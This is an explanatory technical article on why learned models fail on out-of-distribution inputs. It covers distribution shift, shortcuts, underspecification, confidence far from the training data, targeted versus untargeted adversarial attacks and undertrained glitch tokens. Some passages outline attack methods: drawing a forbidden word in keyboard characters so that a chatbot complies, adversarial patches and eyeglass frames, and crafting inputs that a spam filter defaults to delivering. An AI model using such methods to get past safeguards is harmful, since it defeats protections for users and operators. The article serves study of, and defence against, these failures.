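# Out-of-distribution inputs: why it is easier to make a learned model fail than to choose what it does

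## Training data, unfamiliar inputs and two kinds of attack

A learned model is a program whose behaviour engineers fit to examples instead of writing by hand. Spam filters, image classifiers and the large language models behind chatbots are all learned models. They tend to work well on inputs that resemble their examples, but their behaviour is much harder to predict on other inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD). Some OOD inputs occur by accident, and others come from attackers who want the model to fail. An attacker may want any failure or a specific one. A specific failure is usually harder to cause, though how much harder depends heavily on the circumstances.

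### Fitting a model to examples

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 labels. It is a function: pixel values go in, a label comes out, and a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, settles which label goes with which pixels. To fit it, engineers collect photographs with correct labels and pick a loss function, which returns a large number for a bad answer and a small one for a good answer. An algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps, each meant to reduce the average loss. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, write that average, over $m$ examples, as

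$$\hat r(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its correct label, $f$ the classifier and $\ell$ the loss. Only the $m$ examples appear in the sum. A photograph unlike any of them has no direct effect on the weights, and what the classifier does with it is a by-product of fitting the rest.

Engineers then check the classifier on photographs that were not used to fit it. These normally share the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of inputs from which the training examples came, and when they do, the check is very useful. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that, with enough examples, the average loss on the training set approaches the average loss over the whole distribution. However, this result applies only to the average loss on that one distribution.

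Average accuracy weights each kind of input by how often it appears, so a classifier can score 99 percent while failing on every photograph of some rare kind. High averages can hide failures in current models too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The sample is biased, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a group counted only if the model got all four variants right on four tries each, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. If a model with 97 percent accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 61 percent of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. The single-try average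 doesn't show which questions those are, and someone looking for a failure would want to know.

Changing the distribution is a separate problem. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writes it as

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

where $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ is the distribution met in use, $R$ is the average loss under each, and $\Delta$ is the cost of moving from one to the other. Tests on data from $P$ measure the first term and leave the second open. A model can have almost no loss under $P$ and still fail under $Q$: the new inputs may lie where there were no examples, or the correct answers may now follow a different rule.

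The model may also have learned a shortcut. In Zhao's toy case, one feature always determines the right answer, and another agrees with it most of the time in the training data. If the second feature is easier to exploit, the model may learn to rely on it. If that agreement later reverses, the model will appear to follow the opposite rule, and a test on the original data would not have revealed the problem.

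Zhao concludes that with no assumption linking $P$ and $Q$, it is logically possible for a model to be perfect on everything observed and arbitrary elsewhere. In practice $P$ and $Q$ usually have a lot in common, and Zhao notes that training on broad data often helps a model generalize to new settings. Still, performance can drop a lot on unfamiliar inputs. On *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, GPT-4o scored about 93 on familiar images, 58 on one set of unfamiliar images and 42 on another. GPT-4o is an old model, and the size of the drop depends on how the benchmark's builders chose the unfamiliar images.

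### Shifted, unfamiliar and malformed inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training distribution. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts electricity demand from past usage times, temperature and humidity. As the climate changes and people adopt renewable energy, the relations the model learned between these inputs and demand stop holding. Each day's readings may still look normal, because the shift is a property of the whole stream of data.

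An OOD input, by contrast, is a single input that the training distribution would produce rarely or never. If a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is shown a fox, both of its labels are wrong, and the only good response would be to decline to answer. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background may be just as unfamiliar, but it has a correct label, so it is fair to blame the classifier for missing it.

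A pathological input is a malformed or extreme input that sets off abnormal behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, text copied from a badly scanned document may reach a translation tool as a run of broken symbols and make the tool print one word over and over. Most pathological inputs are OOD, but many OOD inputs are not pathological. When the classifier is given the fox, for instance, it returns "dog" without any visible malfunction.

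No training distribution has a sharp boundary, so someone has to choose how unlikely an input must be before it counts as OOD. This choice is harder for large language models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that developers train these models in several stages on different data, starting with a huge body of text, then examples of instructions and responses, then data such as human preferences between answers. A coding request in an odd format might be familiar from the first stage but not the second. The model then has the knowledge it needs but fails to follow the instruction, which requires a different fix than missing knowledge would. Developers also often keep the first-stage data secret, so outsiders who call an input OOD for a commercial chatbot are usually making an educated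 guess.

### Where unusual inputs come from

A model may receive unfamiliar inputs because its setting has changed, as when a hospital buys a model trained on data from another hospital's patients or someone installs a camera in a new climate. A user may also send something odd without meaning any harm, or an adversary, someone who picks inputs to make the model behave badly, may search for one that works. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists domain shifts, rare edge cases and adversarial input as causes of predictions that are both overconfident and wrong. The resulting errors can look the same to an outside observer.

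How often a bad input arrives depends on its source. A change in the world affects many inputs at once, so anyone who keeps checking the model's outputs against correct answers has a decent chance of noticing. Odd inputs from users are rare, and the rarer they are, the less harm they should be expected to do. If one photograph in a million triggers some fault, a service that handles a million photographs a month should expect the fault about once a month. But an adversary can search for such a photograph and then send it every time, so its rarity protects the service only by making it harder to find.

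The US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. This makes sense for a security document, but the underlying weaknesses can be the same, since an adversary can exploit a fault that users already run into by accident.

An adversarial input may look normal to a person. The adversary often starts from an ordinary input and makes a small change, called a perturbation. In the standard image case, the change is so slight that people still recognise the object, but the classifier's label changes. Such a photograph can still be OOD in the sense used here, because a camera would practically never produce that pattern of pixel changes. Other perturbations are visible but seem harmless, like the black and white stickers that researchers put on road signs to fool a sign classifier. Real attackers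 often use cruder methods than researchers do. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake pages built to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring instead of mathematical optimisation.

### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

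Suppose the classifier with 1,000 labels receives a photograph of a teapot. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any of the 999 wrong labels, such as "vase" or "submarine". A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the one label that the adversary chose in advance, such as "traffic light". The other 998 wrong labels count as failures.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) expresses this distinction using a set of acceptable labels $\mathcal{T}$. For an untargeted attack, $\mathcal{T}$ contains every label except the true one, and for a targeted attack it contains a single label. An untargeted attack on the photograph alters the pixels to raise the loss on "teapot", the true label, without selecting which label replaces it. A targeted attack alters them to lower the loss on the chosen label, "traffic light".

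A decision region is the set of all inputs to which a model gives the same output. The classifier divides the space of possible photographs into up to 1,000 such regions. An untargeted attack only has to move the teapot photograph out of the teapot region, but a targeted attack has to move it into the traffic-light region, which may be small or far from that photograph.

NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition systems. A wearer trying to avoid a watch list may only need the system not to recognise them, while one trying to get through another person's locked door needs it to recognise them as that person.

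The terms "targeted" and "untargeted" can also apply to models that don't output labels. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, extends the untargeted case to generated text, where the aim may be just to make the output incoherent. A targeted attack would make a language model write a particular sentence. "Any wrong output" needs a more careful definition for a language model than for a classifier with 1,000 labels, because a language model has vastly more possible outputs and many of them are acceptable.

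### Access, perturbation size and success rate

How hard an attack is depends on what the adversary knows. With white-box access, the adversary knows the model's parameters and can calculate which small change to each pixel would change the loss fastest. NIST's broader definition also includes knowledge of the training data and the model's design. With black-box access, the adversary sees only the model's outputs. These may include a confidence score for each label or only the final label, which gives much less information. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can still fool classifiers with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. In a transfer attack, the adversary builds the input against a different model that is open to inspection, then tries it on the real target.

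An adversary who knows the defence can design an attack specifically for it, which is called an adaptive attack. According to NIST, researchers have a history of publishing defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, so results against attackers who know nothing about the defence deserve some suspicion.

Perturbation size is how much the adversary changed the input. Researchers normally count an attack only if the change stays within a set limit, since otherwise an adversary could replace the picture of the teapot with one of a traffic light. For images, they may measure the largest change to any one pixel, the number of pixels changed, or the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared pixel changes. Text has no equally natural measure, because two prompts can mean the same thing but have few characters in common. For example, NIST mentions an attack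 that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that refuses a request containing the plain word may comply when the word is drawn.

An attack's success rate is the share of attempts that achieve its goal, so the figure means little without a stated goal. Suppose an adversary perturbs 100 teapot photographs that a model had labelled correctly, and the model then mislabels 80 of them, including 5 as "traffic light". The success rate is 80 percent if the goal was any wrong label (an untargeted attack), but 5 percent if the goal was "traffic light" (a targeted attack).

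Attack success rates also depend on the number of tries. An attack that works one time in twenty will succeed at least once in fifty independent tries about 92 percent of the time, so the same attack could be reported as 5 percent successful in a paper that counts single tries and 92 percent in one that counts the best of fifty. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens careless use of these rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. With language models, the rate also depends on who decides that an output was bad, and the same paper notes that the judge is often another, imperfect model.

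### How the two goals compare

For the same model, access and perturbation limit, causing some failure is never harder than causing a chosen one, because an attack that makes the model label a teapot "traffic light" also makes it label the teapot incorrectly. The difference in difficulty varies greatly, and the ratio of 999 wrong labels to one chosen label does not measure it.

When an adversary can see inside the model (white-box access), forcing a chosen error can take only a modestly larger change to the input than forcing any error. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, attacked image classifiers with 10 to 30 labels. To succeed on 90 percent of images, forcing a chosen wrong label required changes with a mean squared error averaging about 2.2 to 3.9 times that needed to force any wrong label, and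 up to 6.5 times for the hardest target. For their highest-resolution photographs of vegetable seeds, this works out to a typical change per pixel of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about 1.7. The difference grows when the adversary cannot see inside the model. It also changes for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account, because an adversary can sometimes write down the action they want the agent to take.

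## What a model computes when an input is unlike its training data

A classifier does the same arithmetic on a strange photograph as on an ordinary one, and still returns a label. Good performance on the training distribution does not determine that label, because many settings of the weights give nearly the same answers there and different answers elsewhere. Which of these settings training produces depends partly on chance and partly on which patterns in the examples were easiest to use. The resulting errors are hard to predict but far from random, which affects how much an adversary can control.

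### Equal test scores, different models

This problem can arise without a neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people at first grows at a daily rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the early case counts show growth of 0.3 per day. A disease with $\beta = 1.3$ and $D = 1$ and one with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$ fit these counts equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 3 percent of the population would be ill with the one-day disease and about 40 percent with the ten-day disease.

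D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) introduce *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* with an epidemic model of this kind. When they fitted it to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting algorithm started. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same loss on the training distribution, $R_P$. The $R_Q$ of these models can differ a lot, and engineers cannot choose between them using ordinary tests.

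D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. On ordinary test photographs they averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely helped predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

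Copies with similar average accuracy can also disagree on many individual inputs. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the copies all scored close to 26 percent, but any two gave different labels to 51 percent of the photographs, compared with 16 percent on ImageNet. Part of this increase comes from the choice of objects, since the copies disagreed on about 25 percent of the ImageNet photographs that show the same categories. Someone who knew one copy well could have predicted how often another would fail on ObjectNet, but not which wrong label it would return.

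These accuracy figures are out of date, and larger models do better. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a bigger classifier, first trained on a much larger image collection, which scored 56 percent on the pixelated photographs. Pairs of copies disagreed less often, on 6 percent of ImageNet images and 25 percent of ObjectNet images, but they still disagreed about four times as often on the unfamiliar images.

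Similar effects appeared in a medical system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions that differed only in the random starting point for the last stage of training behaved similarly on images from familiar types of camera. On images from a camera type missing from the training data, some versions differed markedly from others in how closely their stated confidence matched their actual accuracy. A hospital using that type of camera would therefore need to test the specific version it bought.

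D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simple network mathematically and showed that an adversary can exploit these differences. A small shift of the inputs, chosen for one copy, roughly triples that copy's error but barely changes the error of an independently trained copy. The adversary has to know which copy they face, because the direction of the harmful shift depends on random choices made in training.

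### Shortcuts

Random seeds explain why similar models fail differently, but some failures are common to nearly every model trained on the same data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace many of these to shortcuts, which are decision rules that work on the usual tests and fail when conditions change. Their toy example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network they trained used location, so its accuracy fell to random guessing on images where location no longer indicated the category. The developers meant it to use shape, but the training images were consistent with all three rules, and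 more images of the same kind wouldn't help.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a shortcut in a realistic medical task. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2 percent of the scans showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 percent did. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above one without, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. On new scans from the two training sites together, the network scored 0.931. On scans from Indiana, which supplied no training data, it scored 0.815.

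The pooled score was high largely because the network could distinguish the two sites, and a scan from Mount Sinai was far more likely to show pneumonia. On Mount Sinai scans alone the network scored 0.805, and on NIH scans alone only 0.733, so its lower score in Indiana doesn't show that it became worse there. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95 percent of the NIH scans. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia, but the comparison between the pooled and single-site scores doesn't depend on it.

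They then tested the explanation by sampling patients to set the rate of pneumonia at each of the two training sites. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own sites. When they differed tenfold, its score on the training sites rose, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. This differs from underspecification, because a model that ignored the hospital would have scored worse on the pooled test, so selecting the model with the best score on that test would have favoured the shortcut.

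Testing at another hospital is sensible, but it reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a study of networks that look for COVID-19 in X-rays, warns that the same misleading cues can appear in both the original and the outside data, so a network that relies on them can still pass the outside test.

Larger and newer models also use shortcuts. *Chimera* (2025) tested models that answer questions about diagrams. The models sometimes relied on memorised facts, or on the wording of the question and its answer options, and made little use of the diagram. Models of all sizes did this, and larger ones often did it more. A model that has memorised more facts has more ways to answer without using the diagram, so increasing a model's size may improve its scores on ordinary diagrams while making it less sensitive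 to a diagram that contradicts those facts.

### Patterns that people do not notice

The star and moon positions in Geirhos and colleagues' example are obvious once someone points them out, but other predictive patterns are nearly invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image classifiers rely on many such patterns, and that small perturbations fool them by changing those patterns.

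Their definition uses two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, after rescaling so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary makes the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

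A useful feature is non-robust if perturbing the image can stop it from predicting the label. Training on ordinary images rewards robust and non-robust features equally, because the training loss is computed on unperturbed images.

To test whether non-robust features help on normal photographs, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. For each training image, such as a dog, they picked a target label, such as "cat". They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier returned "cat", then stored the altered image with that label. To a person, the new training set looks badly mislabelled. They trained a fresh classifier on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images.

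With target labels picked at random, the new classifier got 63.3 percent of the normal test images right, compared with 95.3 percent for ordinary training and 10 percent for guessing. Some of that accuracy might come from traces of visible features that the perturbations added, a concern Ilyas and colleagues credit to Gabriel Goh. They also ran a stricter version in which all dogs got one wrong label, all cats got another, and so on. Relying on visible content would then give wrong answers on normal images, but the classifier still got 43.7 percent right, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for normal photographs.

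This doesn't explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that don't use such features, and a new classifier trained on those examples can't learn to label normal images. But the experiment shows why an adversary who can inspect the model may be able to choose its error. A perturbation towards "cat" can add patterns that accompany cats in the training data, so the adversary can steer the model towards that label instead of just disturbing the picture. Other models trained on similar data may have learned the same patterns, so the perturbation may also work on them.

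### Confidence far from the training data

Classifiers usually return a confidence with each label. In a common type of network, this confidence can rise when an input is unfamiliar, and there is a mathematical reason for this.

Take a classifier with two classes, A and B, and a single input number $x$. Suppose the score for A minus the score for B is $3x - 1$. The standard formula turns this difference into a confidence in A:

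$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3x-1)}}$$

At $x = 1$ the difference is 2 and the confidence is 88 percent. At $x = 10$ the difference is 29, and the confidence falls short of 100 percent by less than one part in a trillion. If all the training examples had $x$ between 0 and 1, they give no reason to be surer at 10 than at 1. The confidence rises because the line $3x - 1$ keeps going up as $x$ increases.

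Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that something similar happens in ReLU networks, which include many image classifiers. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the pattern of units passing numbers on stays the same, every class score is a linear function of the input. The network has finitely many units, so these patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides.

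Multiplying an input $x$ by a larger and larger number $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a straight line. The line can't leave a flat-sided region of this kind and later re-enter it, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region. From there, the differences between class scores change at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. One class's score normally rises further and further above the others, and the model's confidence in that class approaches 100 percent. The proof covers almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any region. Identical slopes would be very unusual in a trained network.

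The theorem holds only for inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. They therefore also measured confidence on valid images. The table shows the average confidence of two of their normally trained networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. Each has ten labels, so a network that split its confidence equally would give each label 10 percent.

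| Input | Digit classifier | Photograph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 99% | 95% |
| Images of another kind (clothing for the digit classifier, house numbers for the photograph classifier) | 65% | 80% |
| Random noise | 46% | 82.5% |
| Noise adjusted by an adversary to raise confidence | 100% | 100% |

Both classifiers were less confident on plain noise than on ordinary images, though only slightly so for the photograph classifier. An adversary could remove the difference entirely by searching near a noise image for one that the network classified with high confidence. The adjusted images still looked nothing like digits or photographs.

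Hein and colleagues also tested the scaling directly. Multiplying random noise by about 8 was typically enough to make the photograph classifier 99.9 percent confident. This pushes most pixels above the maximum valid value, but after they brought the pixels back into the valid range, the classifier was still more than 95 percent confident on 99.9 percent of these images. So the high confidence can occur on valid images, although these are extreme and a camera would be unlikely to produce them.

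### Drift towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found what looks like the opposite tendency. As inputs became less familiar, predictions often moved towards a single constant output. This output was close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input at all:

$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{c} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(c, y_i)$$

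Here $c$ is a single answer used for all $N$ training examples. For a classifier with the usual loss, $f^{*}$ is the share of each label in the training data. If 60 percent of the examples were dogs and 40 percent were cats, the best constant guess gives every picture a 60 percent chance of being a dog.

Kang and colleagues looked for this drift in models trained on eight datasets. For photographs, the unfamiliar inputs included blurred or noisy versions, sketches, artistic renditions, clip art, and new kinds of animal within familiar groups. Other models received skin images from patients in a different country, blurred faces, or Amazon reviews from new users. The researchers scored how unfamiliar each test set was by how easily a small model could learn to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The average distance between predictions and the constant guess tended to shrink as this score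 rose, for both images and text, and with three loss functions.

The evidence is weaker for text than for images. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues made the shift larger by keeping only the new reviews that the model had misclassified. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the constant guess.

Their explanation starts with what one layer does. A layer takes a list of numbers $h$ from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a list of fixed numbers $b$ called biases, and applies a simple function $\sigma$ to the result:

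$$h_{\text{next}} = \sigma(Wh + b)$$

After training, $W$ responds strongly only to the combinations of numbers that training inputs tend to produce. Unfamiliar inputs match these combinations less well, so $Wh$ is smaller. This shrinkage builds up from layer to layer, while the biases stay the same size because they don't depend on the input, so they eventually account for most of the output. When Kang and colleagues set the incoming signal to zero near the end of a network, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant guess.

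They measured these steps in small networks for digits and photographs and found the same trends in a larger ImageNet network. They also proved that signals can collapse this way in a simplified type of network. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs don't match the favoured combinations, but that depends on the input.

Kang and colleagues report two cases where the drift did not happen, one of which is adversarial input. They changed images of digits in the direction that increased a classifier's loss. The changed images were less familiar than ordinary digits, but the classifier's predictions were further from the constant guess. The signals inside the network also grew instead of shrinking, possibly because the attack had aligned the inputs closely with the weights.

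The other case was a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph. On blurred faces it drifted towards the constant guess, but speckled noise made it estimate higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise supplied a strong version of a shortcut the model already used, so the noisy images were not unfamiliar in the way that moves estimates towards the constant guess.

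A language model's default output can be a sentence. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model, to answer questions, including some about things it did not know. When the training data gave the correct answers to these questions, the model produced more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the training data gave "I don't know" instead, the model gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. Its answers to familiar questions were mostly correct in both cases. The developers effectively chose the default through how they labeled the questions the model couldn't answer.

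### How both results can hold

The line $3x - 1$ shows how both findings can be true. The term $3x$ is the signal from the input and $-1$ is the bias. When $x is very large, the signal is much larger than the bias, and the confidence in A approaches 100 percent. When $x$ is close to zero, the signal is negligible and the difference is about $-1$, which gives class B a confidence of 73 percent whatever the input was. If 73 percent of the training examples belonged to B, this is the best constant guess.

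Hein and colleagues keep an input's content fixed and increase its magnitude, so the signal grows. Kang and colleagues mostly change the content and leave the pixels within their usual range, and the signal then tends to shrink. "Far from the training data" can describe either change. Random noise falls somewhere in between, which may be why the digit classifier's confidence fell by half on noise while the photograph classifier's hardly moved. Because the drift is only a tendency and may be small, a detector that relies on low confidence will miss some unfamiliar inputs.

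An adversary isn't restricted to natural inputs and can search for ones with a strong signal, such as the adjusted noise in Hein and colleagues' experiment and the altered digits in Kang and colleagues' experiment. Results about natural inputs are therefore weak evidence of what an adversary can find.

### Distribution shift in current models

Current models have much broader training data than those in these experiments, so fewer everyday inputs are unfamiliar to them, but small changes can still matter. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) tested what happens when the instructions around a question use a different template from the one in training. It used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that takes images and text, after further training with a standard method that rewards good answers. When the template changed, the model's score fell by 4.4 percentage points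 on a test of mathematics with images and by 6.7 points on questions about pathology images. After training with a modified method that discourages dependence on the template, the same change raised the model's mathematics score by 0.3 points and lowered its pathology score by only 0.8. This suggests that most of the loss came from how the model had learned to respond to the template, and that the developers could have avoided it.

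A model may do worse on unfamiliar questions because they are harder rather than because they are unfamiliar. To separate these causes, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares models trained on one group of real user prompts with models trained on a second group, which is unfamiliar to the first models. If both do badly on the second group, its prompts are probably difficult. The study uses 192 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets and 81 models.

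Developers can also try to correct for a shift by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) shows that this may not be enough, because reweighting corrects only for differences that the model's internal representation of the text captures. Suppose two companies have customer reviews that read alike, but their labellers used different standards for what counts as a complaint. Reweighting the text would not remove that difference. Lin and colleagues derive a limit on how large the remaining error can be, but the limit depends on how much the hidden factors matter. The available data don't directly reveal this, so a developer has to assume a plausible range.

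Most of these studies use small open models, so they may overstate the problem for the strongest models, for which direct evidence is limited. Kelly and colleagues know of no earlier benchmark that tests both repeated runs and close variants of a question across basic text and image tasks. Their results, described earlier, show that the best models still have clusters of errors on easy questions.

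### Unpredictable, but not random

A model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is unpredictable in the sense that the model is often wrong in ways its developers did not foresee and could not have learned about from ordinary test scores. The behaviour still comes from a fixed calculation. A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same label each time it receives the same image. A language model may pick its words at random, but a fixed calculation determines their probabilities.

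The errors also follow patterns. The pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, and the age model gave speckled faces higher ages. An adversary who discovers such a pattern can use it to choose an error, for instance by adding speckle to a photograph to raise the model's age estimate. An adversary who can run the model many times can try different inputs and keep those that produce the desired output, without understanding the pattern.

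A default output gives the adversary little control over which label the model picks. Suppose the adversary replaces the teapot photograph with something so unfamiliar that the classifier's output moves close to its constant guess. With 1,000 equally common labels, that guess gives each label nearly the same probability, and small remaining differences decide which one ranks first. The top label will very likely not be "teapot", which is enough for an untargeted attack. But it will very rarely be "traffic light", and making the input even stranger won't help. To get "traffic light", the adversary needs an input that produces a strong signal for that label.

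*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shows how much an attack's goal can matter when conditions change. It tested adversarial patches, printed patterns that disrupt a vision system, on models that locate objects. In the original setting, InternVL3-2B, a small model that takes images and text, failed 57.7 percent of the time, nearly always by overlooking the object. On driving images from Waymo, a self-driving car company, which nobody had used to design the patches, the model failed 35.4 percent of the time but overlooked the object in only 4.6 percent of cases. Most of these failures involved putting the object in the wrong place or reporting a different one.

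In this move, the success rate of an adversary who wanted any failure would have fallen by less than half, while that of an adversary who needed the model to miss the object would have fallen by more than nine-tenths. A wrong location may be more dangerous than a missed object, since the researchers note that the rest of the system can't detect location errors. The result also depends on the model. On the Waymo images, three conventional object detectors in the same study still failed mainly by missing objects.

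Sometimes a model's default output is the one an adversary wants. If 80 percent of a spam filter's training messages were legitimate, its best constant guess is "not spam". A spammer who makes a message unfamiliar enough to trigger that guess gets it delivered, so causing an error takes the same work as choosing one. The same would be true of any system that approves by default.

Developers can reduce this risk by making the model's default output a cautious one. Kang and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible action. The reward was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A label chosen without seeing the image has a one-in-ten chance of being right, so its expected reward is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, which is worse than the 0 for declining. As the researchers added noise to the images, the model declined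 more often, whereas an ordinary classifier continued to return labels. This method works only when an unfamiliar input produces the default output, and Kang and colleagues' adversarial digits did not produce it.

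## Malformed and unusual inputs to language models

An image classifier receives pixel values, which are already numbers, but a language model needs a separate program, called a tokenizer, to turn text into numbers. This step can cause faults because the tokenizer may produce a symbol that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Other odd inputs, such as an encoded request or a message that looks unfinished, cause errors because the model misinterprets what the sender wants.

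### How a token can stay untrained

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Their builders split a sample of text into bytes and run an algorithm that joins the most common adjacent pair into a new token. If "t" and "h" are the most common pair, "th" becomes a token, and a later step may join "th" and "e". The algorithm repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, which was 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

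A string gets its own token by being frequent in the text sample used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, to single files. One file repeated a long run of placeholder Latin. Another held the answers to a word game and supplied several Swiss German words.

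For each token the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding, which it looks up whenever the token appears in its input. Like the model's other weights, an embedding starts at random values, and each training step adjusts it:

$$e \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,e - \eta g$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, $\eta$ is the step size, and $g$ is the gradient, the direction of change in $e$ that raises the loss fastest. The term $\lambda$ is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, $g$ is zero for the input embedding of any token that does not appear in that step's text. After $n$ such steps, the embedding is $(1-\eta\lambda)^n$ times its starting value. If each step shrinks it by one part in 100,000, about 0.7 percent remains after half a million steps. Without weight decay, the embedding keeps its random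 starting values. In both cases, it holds no information about the text the token stands for.

The model also has trouble writing an undertrained token. At each step of training, it scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one, and training lowers the scores of the wrong candidates. If a token is never the right answer, training only lowers its score. When a user asks the model to repeat such a token, the model can't read it properly and has also learned never to produce it.

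### From SolidGoldMagikarp to current models

Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They were grouping GPT tokens with similar embeddings, and the same strange strings kept turning up near the centres of the groups, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" (the leading space is part of the token). A web search explained little, so they asked ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it answered "182".

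They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and passed the few thousand suspicious ones to ChatGPT in lists of 50. This left 374 that the models could not repeat reliably. About 241 of these were fragments of ordinary words that the model completed, such as turning "ysics" into "physics". For the other 133 or so, GPT-3's output was much stranger: a claim that it couldn't hear the user, an unrelated word spelled out, or an insult.

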